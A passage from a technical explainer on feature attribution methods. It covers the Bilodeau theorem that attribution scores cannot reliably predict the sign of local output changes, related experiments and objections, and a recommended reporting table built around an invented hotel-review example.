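Suppose that a user looks at a feature's score and guesses whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased slightly. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the probability of guessing correctly when the output would rise, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ the probability when it would fall, each for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

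$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1.$$

A coin toss already gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both, so it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether a model's output is rising or falling.

This is a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't mean that scores mislead for every model. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the score and the slope differ in sign for a simple family of functions, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline, they differ between 25% and 50% of the time.

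They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including a regression task of predicting the age of abalone, and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tried to infer from each feature's score whether raising or lowering the feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better or worse than random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

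*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem assumes complex functions with many linear pieces and that it provides no solution. The first objection seems overstated, because the proof needs only two linear pieces outside the small range. The theorem in *Sum-of-Parts* covers much simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and the paper's solution is to score groups of features instead of single features.

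A common defence of attribution is that the scores measure contribution and shouldn't be judged as measures of sensitivity. In the example, replacing the feature with its baseline value lowers the output, so the score would pass the signed replacement test. Bilodeau and colleagues blame the failures partly on this mismatch, and they prove that the plain gradient, which isn't complete, does measure sensitivity for small enough changes. The Lorenz-63 results also fit this defence, because each kind of method agreed best with the reference for the quantity it is meant to measure. Sarpong and Commey draw a related distinction between attribution and causal effects, which concern what would happen if someone intervened to change a feature.

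The defence is sound, but it rules out a use that many people have in mind. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. A score near zero doesn't justify that conclusion, since positive and negative effects may have cancelled out. A better way to test for an effect is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works but can take many runs. Detecting whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features could take about 20,000 runs, even if its output can't change abruptly.

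For text, the practical question is usually what a particular edit would do, and one more run of the model answers it.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey want studies to state five choices: what an absent feature means, the reference, the path, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Not every method involves all five. For signed scores from a regression model, readers also need to know how accurate the total is and how much the signs depend on the baseline. A report on the invented hotel review could contain the following:

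| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The number that the scores explain, and its unit | Predicted rating in stars, after the sigmoid and rescaling |
| Reference value | The model's output at the baseline | 3.30 stars |
| Baseline | The exact vector or set of examples, and which tokens stayed the same | Mask token in all five word positions, with special tokens unchanged |
| Path | The method, the route from baseline to input and the number of steps | Integrated gradients, straight line, 300 steps |
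| Aggregation | How the analyst combined coordinates, word pieces and baselines | Summed over coordinates and word pieces, with one baseline |
| Completeness gap | The sum of the scores minus the difference in output, in the output's unit | 0.004 stars |
| Sign stability | The share of signs that hold, and the baselines compared | 60% of words and 86% of total absolute score, across mask, padding and vocabulary mean |

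For Shapley values, the report should give the number of sampled orders instead of the number of steps. If the analyst ran the signed replacement test, the report should also list the replacements and give the pass rates for positive and negative scores, next to the results for random words.
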